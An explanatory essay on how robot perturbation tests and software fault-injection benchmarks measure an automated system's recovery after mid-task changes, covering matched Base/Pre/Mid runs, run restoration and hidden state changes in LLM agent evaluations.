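# What robot perturbation tests teach about evaluating recovery in software agents

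## How recovery is tested in robots and in software agents

A recovery test checks whether an automated system can still finish its task after something goes wrong partway through. Robot researchers usually disturb the scene while the robot is moving, by shifting the object the gripper is about to close on or pushing the arm. Language-model agents work through a task by calling tools or operating a computer over many steps. To test them in a similar way, evaluators make a tool fail or change a record that the agent has already read. Most benchmarks in both fields don't disturb the environment after the first action begins, so an ordinary success rate provides little evidence of how well a system recovers.

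### A block taken away, a function switched off

In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, while a person interfered with the robot's work. They ran roughly five such trials on each of four tasks. In the block-placing task, the person moved the block before the gripper reached it, took it away in mid-transport and put it back at the start, or undid the work after the robot had placed the block correctly and was drawing its arm back. Similarly, in the gear-assembly task, a person returned one gear to its original position after all three were in place.

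The team reports that the PRTS model recovered consistently. Two comparison models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, did worse. π0 mostly continued through a fixed sequence of phases, so all three disturbances to the block disrupted it. π0.5 could follow a block that moved before the grasp, but it often treated a task as finished after someone had undone it, most clearly in the late block and gear disturbances. Without interference, π0.5 and the PRTS model had each completed the gear assembly in all 20 trials, so the ordinary success rate did not reveal the difference between them.

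These trials give little evidence of how large that difference is. Zhang and colleagues call them qualitative stress tests and give no table of success rates. Because a person created the disturbances by hand, the three models may not have faced identical ones. The team credits the recovery to a training objective that estimates how reachable the goal is from the current state. They also trained a version without that objective, but compared the two versions only on simulated benchmarks where nothing changes mid-run.

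*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested software agents by switching off functions instead of moving blocks. The agents answered 830 database questions by writing code that called functions, and had to find the right ones among 4,450 with a search tool. The function names are meaningless, so an agent has to read the documentation. Every question can be answered in at least two ways. For example, to list the employees who report to Shelley, an agent can make a single call that takes the manager's first name, or look up Shelley's employee number with one function and pass it to another. The evaluators left another route open but replaced the first relevant function the agent tried with a version that always fails and returns the message "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

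Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when nothing failed and 41.1% when the function it chose first failed. GPT-4o went from 60.5% to 38.4%, and three open-weight models lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy. The error message was explicit, so the agents could tell that a function was down. Much of the difficulty was in finding a substitute. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and gave the model Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, the fault reduced its accuracy only slightly. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the ability to change course and the ability to search a very large library. A test meant to measure only the former should make the alternative function easy to find.

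The models in that test are also old. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested newer ones on an isolated installation of GitLab, a web application for managing code and tracking issues, and injected faults such as rate limits and lost replies. On three familiar tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case for which an outcome exists, with or without extra advice. This result is much better than the 2025 one, but the test was easier. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report that the agent had to create, an automatic recovery policy ran in every condition, and the agent did not have to search thousands of functions for another plan.

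### The working vocabulary

In robotics, a *policy* is the trained model that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. A *software agent* is a language model that works on a task by calling tools or operating a computer over many steps. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one run.

An *observation* is what reaches the policy or the agent, such as a camera image, a tool's reply or a screenshot. The *authoritative state* is the real condition of the world or the database, and the evaluator judges success against it whether or not anyone has looked at it. In an example from *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the location of a clinic session on a booking portal, and the location then changes in the portal's database. The agent's observation, the page it read, is still in its working context but is now wrong. The correct booking is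 the one that matches the database.

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change that the evaluator makes during a run. In software, this is called *fault injection*, and the evaluator alters a tool call, its reply or the stored state. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an injector sits between the agent and its tools, lets calls through until one matches the chosen target, and intercepts it. What happens to later calls depends on how long the fault is meant to last. Designers also decide whether to signal the fault to the agent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolMaze, that includes both transient and permanent versions of explicit and implicit failures. There is no sharp line between an implicit failure and a *silent change*, which produces no notice at all.

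An agent's recovery rate depends so much on the type of fault that a single overall figure means little. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of arithmetic, with various faults written into the prompts and 30 runs for each type. When a tool failed, the model did the arithmetic itself and recovered every time. It never recovered from polluted context, conflicting results from sub-agents or a premature action, and retrying only reproduced the error. Changing only the wording, to present the task as a business problem, lowered the recovery rate for tool failures from 100% to 70%. The test was small, and faults written into a prompt are a poor substitute for faults in a live tool.

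*Recovery* means reaching a correct end after a disturbance that has made the current course wrong. It differs from task success because a run can succeed without recovery if the disturbance comes too late to matter, and an agent can handle the disturbance properly and then fail at something unrelated. Models also rank differently on the two. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents inside the environments and action histories of runs that had already failed. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on the benchmark's terminal tasks from a fresh start and markedly better in the recovery setting.

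### Why one slip can ruin a robot's run

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People guide a robot through a task many times, and each demonstration produces a trajectory containing the instruction, the observations and the demonstrator's action at every step. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the demonstrated action from the observation. This procedure, called behaviour cloning, has no notion of a goal and no penalty for reaching a bad state. The model learns what a competent person did in the situations that person encountered.

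Competent people seldom get into bad situations, so their demonstrations contain few of them. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the cup, the next camera image may show a scene that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, where the model's predictions are unreliable. A poor prediction then moves the arm into a scene even less like the demonstrations.

Errors can accumulate quickly over a run. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while the scene resembles its training data, and a run lasts T steps. If a slip had no after-effects, the expected number of wrong steps would be εT. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and every step after the first slip is also wrong. A first slip at step t then makes about T − t steps wrong, and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2 when slips are rare. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, that is nearly 20 wrong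 steps per run instead of 0.2.

Real policies do better than the worst case, perhaps partly because demonstrators also make mistakes and the data includes their corrections. A perturbation can instantly put the policy in a state that the demonstrations do not cover, while a slip leads there gradually. The obvious remedy is *recovery data*, training examples that start from a mistake or disturbance and show how to recover. Language models also begin by imitating, in their case text, but their later training adds much more, so the argument needs to be checked before it is applied to software agents.

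### Mapping one test onto the other

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) describes a more exact robot test than having a person reach into the scene. In a simulator, a policy carries out chains of five instructions, and one change happens during one of them. The change may move an object or the camera, alter the lighting, push the arm, make a held block slip from the gripper or revise the instruction. By default, it happens when the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the object named in the instruction. Each of these design choices has a software counterpart.

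| Part of the test | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator changes | An object's position, the camera, the lighting, the arm, the instruction | A tool's availability or reply, a stored record, a permission |
| When | At a point in the motion, such as just before the grasp | At a chosen call, or once the agent has read a certain value |
| How the change becomes visible | Usually in the next camera image | In an error message, or only when the agent reads the record again |
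| What counts as success | The objects end up as the instruction requires | The answer or the stored record is correct; sometimes the agent must also have made certain checks |
| What the evaluator can reset | A simulated scene almost exactly; a physical one by hand and approximately | Files, databases and the agent's message history, by copying them |

An evaluator who changes the scene can affect the result in the success row. CALVIN, the simulator that Pakdamansavoji uses, judges an instruction by comparing the scene with how it looked when the instruction began, so moving a block can complete the task or break it. Pakdamansavoji therefore corrects the reference scene after each such change, and accepts the case only if the verdict stays the same while the robot holds still for 30 steps. An evaluator of software agents who edits a database mid-task needs a similar check, because the edit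 might write the value that the agent was supposed to enter.

Software tests can also define success more strictly, because every read and write is logged. In Gupta's main study, which used older and smaller models, 318 of 1,879 runs ended with the correct files and issues but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final report, and 311 had also skipped required reads.

### Looking again and starting again

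A robot's camera keeps delivering images whether or not anything has signalled a change, so if the block is moved, its new position appears in the next frame. The policy may respond badly, as π0 did, or late, because many policies carry out several actions between observations, but it receives the new information without having to request it. A software agent usually has to request it. In the clinic task of Kadu and colleagues, the page with the session's location shows the new location and stays available throughout, but if the portal gives no notice of the change, the agent sees it only by returning to that page. Two agents that book the wrong clinic may therefore have failed differently, one by never rereading the page and the other by rereading it and booking the old location anyway.

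*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game that falls between the two cases. The agent sees a five-by-five window around it for free at every step, but a wider scan uses energy. Conditions change every 25 steps, and the prompt includes a warning that the environment can change. Even so, the four stronger models did most of their scanning in the earliest steps and almost none later. Some of that may be a sensible way to save energy. GPT-5 mini scanned and probed the most at the start and needed the fewest steps when it won, yet it won less often than the other three on two of the three grid sizes. These rankings are uncertain, with only 50 games per grid size, but a recovery test for software agents has to be able to detect when an agent scans early and then acts on outdated information.

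A software agent's environment is easier to reset exactly than a robot's. An evaluator can copy a database and restore it bit for bit, and *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) goes further by simulating tools whose faults repeat exactly under a fixed random seed. Nobody can put a real block back that precisely, and even robot simulators are hard to reset exactly. Restoring a saved state in CALVIN lets the scene drift by up to 1 cm, so Pakdamansavoji replays every action from the beginning in a fresh process. With this method, 283 of 293 control runs in which nothing was changed reproduced the original exactly.

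The software advantage applies only to what the evaluator controls. Live outside services set their own rate limits, and the model often runs on someone else's servers. In Gupta's study, for example, infrastructure problems cut short 61 of the 1,944 planned runs.

Some changes are hidden from robots too. An arm can block the camera's view of the object it is reaching for. A grasp can begin to slip inside a closed gripper before anything shows in the image, and the forces at the point of contact may not show at all. Zhang and colleagues define their policy's observation as camera images plus the robot's readings of its own posture, without touch sensing. An evaluator can therefore create a change that the policy cannot see at its next look by loosening the robot's grip or moving an object behind the arm.

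## Using matched runs to isolate the effect of a change

Suppose a software agent completes 60% of its tasks after an evaluator makes one of its tools fail. That figure alone is weak evidence about recovery, because the agent might have failed many of the same tasks with every tool working. The fault might also have made the tasks harder even for an agent that knew about it from the start.

Software agents often get different results when they repeat a task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan then compared runs that contained a fault with the same model's fault-free run. The match rate was 39.9% when a tool disappeared, but it stayed within the range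 of ordinary variation after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted reply. Without the comparison between fault-free runs, a reader would have blamed those three faults for many differences that occur anyway.

*UndoBench* (2026) pairs each run that contains a fault with a control run, and measures recovery only on tasks where the agent passed the control. This removes the tasks that the agent can't do at all, but chance can still distort the result. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its attempts at every task and the fault has no effect on it, the agent would pass about 70% of the tasks that it passed in the control, and the other 30% would look like failures to recover. *UndoBench* gives the paired runs identical random seeds, which solves this only if both the model and the environment behave the same way under the same seed.

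### Running each case three times

A control run shows what would have happened without the change. It doesn't separate the difficulty of the changed world from the difficulty of meeting the change halfway through. For that, Pakdamansavoji adds a third run to the robot tests in CALVIN-MAX. The simulator runs each case, a chain with one affected instruction, three times:

- In *Base*, nothing changes.
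- In *Pre*, the change is already in place when the affected instruction begins.
- In *Mid*, the same change arrives while the robot is moving.

After the Base run, the simulator produces Pre by replaying the Base actions up to the start of the affected instruction, making the change and handing control to the policy. For Mid, it replays the actions up to the chosen moment in the motion before making the change, and the policy keeps its memory and any queued actions. If the change is to move a block, the simulator moves it to exactly the same spot in Pre and Mid. All three runs share every action before the affected instruction, so a difference in outcome can't come from chance differences earlier in the chain.

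Let Base, Pre and Mid also stand for the success rates on the affected instruction. Then:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The left side is the total effect of the change. Pre − Base is the effect of the changed world itself, and Mid − Pre is the effect of timing. The equation always holds because Pre cancels out.

X-VLA, one of the policies tested, shows why the split matters. On the cases where the camera shifts, it succeeded in 82.8% of Base runs, 49.4% of Pre runs and 63.8% of Mid runs. The total effect is −19.0 percentage points. From Base and Mid alone, which are all that the earlier benchmark LIBERO-MAX systematically compares, one might conclude that being interrupted cost X-VLA 19 points. In fact the shifted view cost 33.4 points when it was there from the start, and meeting it mid-motion gave 14.4 of them back. (Pakdamansavoji's own table has 33.3, because it subtracts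 before rounding.)

The timing effect is the net result of several factors. A robot interrupted mid-motion may have plans based on a scene that has since changed, and it has fewer steps left. But it has also made progress, which can still help it reach the goal. A positive timing effect means only that the progress helped more than the outdated plans and fewer remaining steps hurt.

### What ten robot policies lost

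Pakdamansavoji ran ten publicly released policies on 1,526 held-out cases each. Most cases draw on a core set of eight changes. Five alter what the policy sees: a shifted camera, sensor noise, new lighting, new surface colours or extra objects on the table. The other three move the target, move the place where an object must go, or put an obstacle in the way.

Across the core changes, every policy lost 4.4 to 9.9 points on the affected instruction. Average success was 69.9% in Base, 60.5% in Pre and 63.0% in Mid. These averages understate the damage done when a change took effect, because that happened in only 45% to 81% of a policy's core cases and the other cases count as no difference.

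Two policies can also lose similar amounts overall while their results on individual cases change differently, and only matched runs show this. Between Base and Mid, the policy FLOWER lost 4.6 points and RoboFlamingo lost 4.4. FLOWER failed 69 cases in Mid that it had passed in Base, and passed 6 that it had failed. For RoboFlamingo the counts were 112 and 51. Some of those 51 gains are probably luck, since any disturbance slightly changes the arm's path, which can change the result of a borderline attempt.

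The effect of timing depended on the kind of change. When a change altered what the robot saw, policies did 5.4 points better if it arrived mid-motion than if it was there from the start (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). Most of this benefit came from sensor noise and extra objects. For physical changes, which in this comparison include pushing the arm and making a held block slip, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, interval −2.2 to +0.9), though a drop of up to about two points remains possible. The gap between the two kinds of change was 6.0 points for the ten policies together, but it was statistically significant for only four of them.

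To find out where the benefit came from, Pakdamansavoji added two diagnostic runs for the visual changes. In the rewind run, the arm and the policy's memory return to their state at the start of the instruction, while the world stays changed. Every policy succeeded more often in Mid than in this run, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. This suggests that a policy copes better with a corrupted view when it is partway through the instruction and has less left to do. If that fully explained the benefit, policies should succeed as often in the rewind run as in Pre, but only three matched Pre within the three-point margin set in advance. Much of the remaining shortfall seems to arise because the rewound robot has fewer steps left than the robot in Pre. With equal step limits, all but one of the gaps shrank to within 1.8 points of zero, although Pakdamansavoji made that check after seeing the results.

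The flush run leaves the arm where it is and discards only the policy's queued actions. X-VLA, which carries out 20 actions between observations, had scored 6.2 points higher in Mid than in the rewound run, and flushing the queue removed 4.7 of those points. The discarded actions had been planned from the clean view and were still good. For FLOWER and two others, most of the benefit came from the arm's position and the policy's memory. Four policies plan again after every action and so have no queue to discard, yet their Mid runs also beat their rewound runs, by 4.0 to 8.1 points.

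Progress is less useful when the target has moved. The gripper turned towards the block's new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. It passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so continuing to reach for the old position was not the usual failure.

The change also lowered success on the instruction after the affected one. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction in both Base and Mid, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one after a change. Where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next was 85.5% in Base, 78.0% in Pre and 77.5% in Mid. The policies apparently did worse because the world was still different, and it hardly mattered when the difference had first appeared. These comparisons include only cases where the policy completed the affected instruction, so they don't estimate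 the effect over all cases.

### Guarding against errors in the test

A five-point effect is small enough that a fault in the test could produce it. At one stage, Pakdamansavoji's results showed FLOWER losing 63 points when something pushed its arm while it carried a block. This happened because the code had not updated the simulator's reference scene after the push. Correcting the error reduced the loss to one point.

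The *null control* is the most direct check for such errors. It replays the run and hands back control as usual, but changes nothing, so any difference from Base measures the error of the method. In 30 null controls per policy, the Mid run gave the same result as Base every time. Of the ten earlier control runs that failed to reproduce the original exactly, seven still had the same outcome on every instruction.

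Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs where the change never happens, for instance because the robot failed an earlier instruction. Pakdamansavoji includes these runs in the success rates with their Base result, but excludes them when comparing the timing effects of different kinds of change. Kraishan drops them entirely, 226 of 1,920 runs. The missing-tool fault, for example, occurred in only 71% of its runs, because it is triggered only when the agent calls a particular tool on the correct path. The remaining runs may therefore be the ones where the agent was already doing well, yet they are compared with all the clean runs. Matched runs largely avoid this bias, because the run before the change is the same in every arm.

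A change can also make the task impossible, in which case failure doesn't measure the ability to recover. One member of the CALVIN-MAX team looked at images from 400 cases, without seeing the outcomes, and judged that a competent robot could still finish the task in 398 of them. The other two were unclear. The review relied on one person and covered only one policy's runs, and only cases that had passed the automatic checks.

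Finally, the team formed its hypotheses on a pilot set of 672 cases, then froze them and the analysis code before running the held-out cases. This precaution mattered because the gap in timing effect between visual and physical changes was 9.3 points on the pilot cases but 6.0 on the held-out ones. However, the team kept its record of the hypotheses internally, so outsiders can't verify it as they could a public registration.

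The evidence is limited to one simulator and mostly to one trained copy of each policy. Three copies of the policy MoDE, trained with different random seeds, differed by three to four points on the pilot cases, about half the size of the effect. About a fifth of the physical changes could not be carried out validly, compared with 0.5% of the visual ones, so the physical group is less complete. For changes to the robot itself, Pre is only an approximation. For example, a block can't slip from the gripper before the robot has picked it up, so in Pre the block lies where it would have fallen.

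### Forking a software agent's run

The clinic booking from the previous section, in which the session's location changes, shows how the design carries over. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Let the agent work undisturbed until it is about to open the page with the location. Save the database, the files, the agent's message history and the state of any running programs.
2. For Base, restore this snapshot and let the agent finish with no change.
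3. For Pre, restore the snapshot, write the new location into the database and let the agent continue. The first location it reads is the new one.
4. For Mid, restore the snapshot and let the agent read the old location. Write the new one into the database before the agent books, and let it continue.

When the agent continues after the read, the database is the same in Pre and Mid. The agent's history differs only in one reply, which gives the new location in Pre and the old one in Mid. The timing effect therefore measures the effect of one outdated reply. This comparison is cleaner than the robot version, where Mid also has a different arm position and fewer steps left. But it stays clean only if the change comes soon after the read. If the agent has already booked the old clinic, it must also cancel that booking in Mid, and the evaluator should treat that case as a separate test.

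The timing effect could well be negative for the software agent. In the robot tests, progress made before a visual change remained useful. Between reading the page and the change, the software agent gains almost nothing except a belief that is now false, and it doesn't have to open the page again. In Pre, a change of address may not make the task any harder, since one clinic is as easy to book as another. Suppose the agent succeeded in 80% of Base runs, 78% of Pre runs and 50% of Mid runs. The total effect of −30 points would then split into −2 for the changed world and −28 for timing, and nearly all of the loss would come from the outdated belief.

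Looking again also takes effort. *ERRAND* (2026) models an agent that starts with recorded facts, any of which may go out of date. The agent can check a fact without extra actions when its task leads past it, but any other check uses actions that could have gone towards the task. Facts away from the agent's route therefore go out of date without the agent noticing. An agent that never rechecks anything may still be acting reasonably if its world rarely changes, so an evaluator who wants to count a missing check as a mistake needs a task where the check is worth the actions it takes.

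Some evidence already suggests that a change lowers performance. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares conversations in which the user states the final request at once with ones in which the user reaches it through revisions. With the same number of turns, the models scored 0.734 when they had the final request from the start and 0.469 when it changed along the way. The robots also did worse when Pakdamansavoji revised an instruction mid-motion, completing the new task 9.4 points less often than when they had it from the beginning. That result comes from a small exploratory set, and only 4 of the 38 failed runs completed the old task instead. In both studies the policy or agent received the new request, so a silent change to a database could do more harm.

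Models can keep using an old value even after a change is announced. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B tracked which files were locked. After announced changes, its answers about a file favoured the last value written out in full, even when that value was out of date. But 106 of the agent's 112 rule violations at log files happened where the last written value was "locked" and still correct. A failure in Mid therefore doesn't prove that the agent held a stale belief. If the agent makes the same error in Base, where its information is right, a stale belief is not the cause.

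Other software changes could produce a positive timing effect. If a search tool goes down after the agent has collected most of what it needs, the earlier results remain valid, much as a robot's progress remained useful after sensor noise began. A designer should therefore separate faults that make further work harder from changes that make earlier information false. Their timing effects could cancel out if averaged together, making it look as if timing had no effect.

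### Restoring the run and repeating it

Forking depends on the restored run being a true copy, and it is easy to miss when software fails to produce one. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random. A fixed script, not a language model, made the calls. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, yet the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determines which calls fail. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every run matched.

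The restored copies all matched one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. An evaluator has to compare a restored run with the original, as the null control does. Final scores were unaffected in all 24 states, so checking only outcomes would also have missed the error. It is unknown whether such small differences would change a language model's behaviour.

Outside services create a harder problem, because nobody can rewind a live website. A recording of its replies works only until the agent sends a request that wasn't in the original run, which may happen soon after the fork. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the action a web agent had originally chosen, the original and altered runs picked the same next action in only 28% of pairs. The evaluator therefore needs a working substitute that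 can answer new requests, such as the private GitLab installation that Gupta used. Because runs can diverge this quickly, comparing how they end makes more sense than comparing them step by step.

Data can be incomplete even with a private installation. In Gupta's main comparison, the measured effect of recovery advice on success was 0.00 points in one condition and +1.06 in another, but both results were inconclusive because some runs had no outcome. In a matched design, one missing run invalidates the whole comparison for that case, so an evaluator should repeat runs that fail for technical reasons, as Pakdamansavoji did.

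The language model also adds variation because it normally picks each word partly at random, so two continuations from the same snapshot can end differently even if nothing was changed. One remedy is to make the model always choose its most probable next word. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text simulator. Replacing one observation with the one from two actions earlier reduced success from 81.33% to 60.00% on 75 tasks.

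They also forked runs to test the effect of making the agent look again. In a separate set of 106 tasks, an immediate extra look after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was still correct, the extra look turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. A prompt or program that forces agents to recheck can therefore cause failures, so evaluators should also test it in runs where nothing has changed.

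Always taking the most probable word doesn't match how people often use agents, which is with random sampling, and a model on a company's servers may still give different answers to the same input. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to keep the sampling but share the randomness between branches. The sampler adds a random number to each candidate word's log-probability and picks the word with the highest total. If the evaluator saves these numbers and reuses them in the other branch, the two branches differ only where the changed input alters the probabilities enough to change which word is picked. This requires control of the sampler, and it probably helps less as the branches become more different.

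For most commercial models, the practical approach is to run several continuations from each snapshot and compare success rates. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a null control. It restores a run, checks that every earlier observation matches the original byte for byte, and repeats the agent's original action before letting it generate new steps. If many of these runs succeed where the original failed, the failure was partly bad luck, and a success after a changed action is weak evidence that the change helped. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns the agent from the altered step and reports the shift in outcomes with confidence intervals, but it was validated only on synthetic models with a known answer.

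A handful of continuations from a single fork can reliably reveal only a very large effect. If the true success rate is 70% in both arms and each arm has ten continuations, the difference between the observed success rates has a standard error of about 20 points. To estimate an average effect, it is usually better to spread the runs over many tasks than to repeat one task many times.

No published study appears to have run all three arms on a software agent, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist. Xiao and colleagues have a run without a change and one with a change partway through, but none with the change in place from the start. *When Users Change Their Minds* compares an early request with a revised one, but its conversations do not branch from a shared history. The clinic study, EnvOS, lacks the run without a change. A run with the change in place from the start should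 be easy to add. An evaluator who has already saved a snapshot before the agent's first read can restore it again and write the new value before the agent reads it.

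## Changes in software that the agent cannot see

A robot's camera shows that a block has moved without the robot having to check, but a software agent may have to reopen a record to find a change, with no sign that there is one. This is the main limit of the robot analogy. A recovery test for software also measures whether the agent checks for changes, and the robot results offer little guidance on that. The test's designer therefore has to decide what changes, when it changes, and how much the agent can find out about it.

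### The four parts of a hidden change

Kadu and colleagues, who built the clinic-booking task, describe a perturbation as ρ = (δ, τ, c, g):

- δ is the *state operator*, the edit to the authoritative state. In the clinic task, it writes a new location into the session's row in the database.
- τ is the *trigger*. The portal must first have served the page with the old location. The agent's next request to the booking form then sets off the edit.
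- c is the *observation channel*, which governs what the agent sees of the change afterwards. It may see nothing, a link to the session's page, or the new location itself.
- g is the *once-only guard*, which stops the edit from happening again if, for instance, the agent reloads the form.

Separating δ from c keeps the change apart from any notice about it. The state always changes first, and the portal then uses the updated record to generate whatever the agent sees. If the notice came first, an agent that checked immediately would find the old location and could reasonably dismiss the notice. The separation also lets an evaluator vary how much the agent learns about the same change.

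The trigger must also be timed carefully, because a change made before the agent opens the page would produce a Pre run instead of a Mid run. Kadu and colleagues therefore log both when the portal served the page and when the model received it, because a page can leave the server without reaching the model. Neither record proves that the model took in the value.

### Booking a clinic and approving a claim

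The experiments take place in a simulated office. In the clinic task, the agent has 48 actions to book a compatible appointment by combining information from mail, a calendar and the portal. In the insurance task, it has 40 actions to approve a claim for the correct amount, which is the smaller of the policy's limit and the claimed sum minus the deductible. The limit changes after the agent has opened the policy page.

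In every condition of the main comparisons, the record changes and the original page stays available. The conditions differ only in what appears just before the agent commits to a booking or an amount. The table gives the number of correct runs.

| Task and model | Nothing shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | not tested | 10/10 |
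| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | not tested | 5/10 |

The reminder in the clinic task linked to the session's page but did not give the new location, and the agent followed the link in only 1 of 16 runs. Adding the location turned 13 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the location made no difference, each of those 13 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. The corrected probability, accounting for all twelve tests in the study, is 0.003.

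Opus 5 never booked the right clinic unaided, but it approved every insurance claim correctly, and it reopened the policy after the change in all ten unaided insurance runs. The wording probably helped, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. But Sonnet 5, given the same insurance instructions, reopened the policy in only one of ten unaided runs and applied the old limit in the other nine. How often an agent rechecks seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a result from one task doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

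The evidence for Sonnet 5 is weaker than the jump from 1 to 9 suggests. The gain is significant in its own pre-registered test (p = 0.008) but not after correction for all twelve tests (p = 0.078). The team finalized the list of twelve after seeing the insurance results, so it treats the correction as a sensitivity check. For Gemini, five cases improved and none got worse. With only five cases that changed, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so the result neither establishes nor rules out an effect. In an earlier round of the clinic task, which the team counts as exploratory, showing the location raised Opus 5's score from 0/10 to 10/10 and Sonnet 5's from 0/10 to 6/10.

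Displaying the current value may have helped because it contradicts what the agent read earlier, draws attention to the location or limit, or saves the actions needed to go back. The experiments can't separate these effects. They also can't measure how much the change hurt performance, because there was no paired run in which nothing changed. The 15/16 result makes it unlikely that Opus 5 was unable to book an appointment. Each case ran only once per condition, so some individual outcomes may be luck.

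### Testing the test before any agent runs

A failed run may mean that the agent missed the change, that the change never happened, or that the grader made a mistake. Kadu and colleagues try to rule out the last two by running scripts through each task before any model attempts it.

One script follows the right procedure and must complete the task after the change. If it can't, the task may be impossible. Other scripts are deliberately flawed. One uses the new value only if the page displays it, so it must fail when the value stays hidden. If it passes anyway, the test case can't distinguish agents that look again from agents that don't.

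These scripts have to run on every generated case, because a sound template can still produce a case that can't detect whether an agent missed the change. Suppose a claim is for 900, the deductible is 100 and the limit falls from 1,000 to 850. The correct amount is 800 before and after the change, so an agent that still uses the old limit passes. If the limit falls to 600 instead, the correct amount becomes 600, and an agent that uses the old limit fails because it still answers 800.

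Further checks confirm that the edit happens once, at the right moment, and changes nothing else. They also confirm that anything displayed matches the database. The grader must reject deliberately corrupted records and accept sound ones. A case is excluded if any check fails or can't run.

Kadu and colleagues planned to repeat the insurance task with an agent that worked only from screenshots, but they cancelled the experiment because of what the checks found. In 18 of 144 page checks, the content did not fit on the screen, and 4 of 404 values were unreadable. If the experiment had gone ahead, some agents might have failed because they couldn't read the policy, and those failures would have been scored as if the agents had missed a change.

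A test can pass the checks and still be flawed. The team found 11 defects during development, seven of them after the faulty code had already scored a model's run. An AI agent that knew the rules but not the code later produced 39 corrupted run records, and the full pipeline accepted 12 of them as clean. The team disputes some of the answers this outside test treated as correct. Even so, an evaluator should read a sample of individual runs before trusting the totals.

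### Replies that contain their own warning

Many tests of "silent" faults give the agent a false reply but leave the authoritative state unchanged. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Explicit faults return an error code, while implicit faults return a well-formed reply with faulty content, such as a negative stock count, a contradiction or a missing field. Faults can be transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

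Recovery means retrying a transient fault, taking another route, or stopping when no route exists. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models when their prompt warned that tools might fail. The implicit rates are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Recovery averages 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, but recovery from explicit permanent faults is already low and has less room to fall, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that agents are better at noticing permanent faults.

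Much of the difficulty for the agent is suspecting that the reply may be wrong. Adding the warning to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's completion rate on tasks with an implicit transient fault from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Even with the warning, both models remained far below their success rates on tasks without faults, which were above 70%.

The clinic task is different because the page was accurate when the agent read it, and closer reading would not have revealed that the location was about to change. An agent could catch a negative stock count by reading carefully, without making another call, so a good ToolMaze score is weak evidence that an agent will recheck a record that looked correct.

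The contents of a warning also matter. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) added a program that compares each tool reply with patterns from fault-free runs. When something looks wrong, the program attaches a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with implicit faults, the notice raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, and extra detail about the problem made no detectable difference.

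An evaluator who calls a fault "announced" should specify whether the notice reports only that something is wrong, gives the correct value, or suggests a way around the problem. In the clinic task, a reminder with a link helped little, while giving the agent the new value helped a great deal. In ToolMaze, the useful part was the list of alternatives, which also spares the agent some of the searching that made Wang and colleagues' test of 4,450 functions so hard.

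In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) compared a wider range of faults. They recorded an agent's run with working tools, then replayed it with one tool reply altered. Five agent configurations each faced ten scenarios for every fault type. The published counts add up to 184 passes out of 200 for tool-execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions, and 95 out of 200 for data-quality faults, such as outdated, contradictory or empty replies. Every configuration did worse on the data-quality faults.

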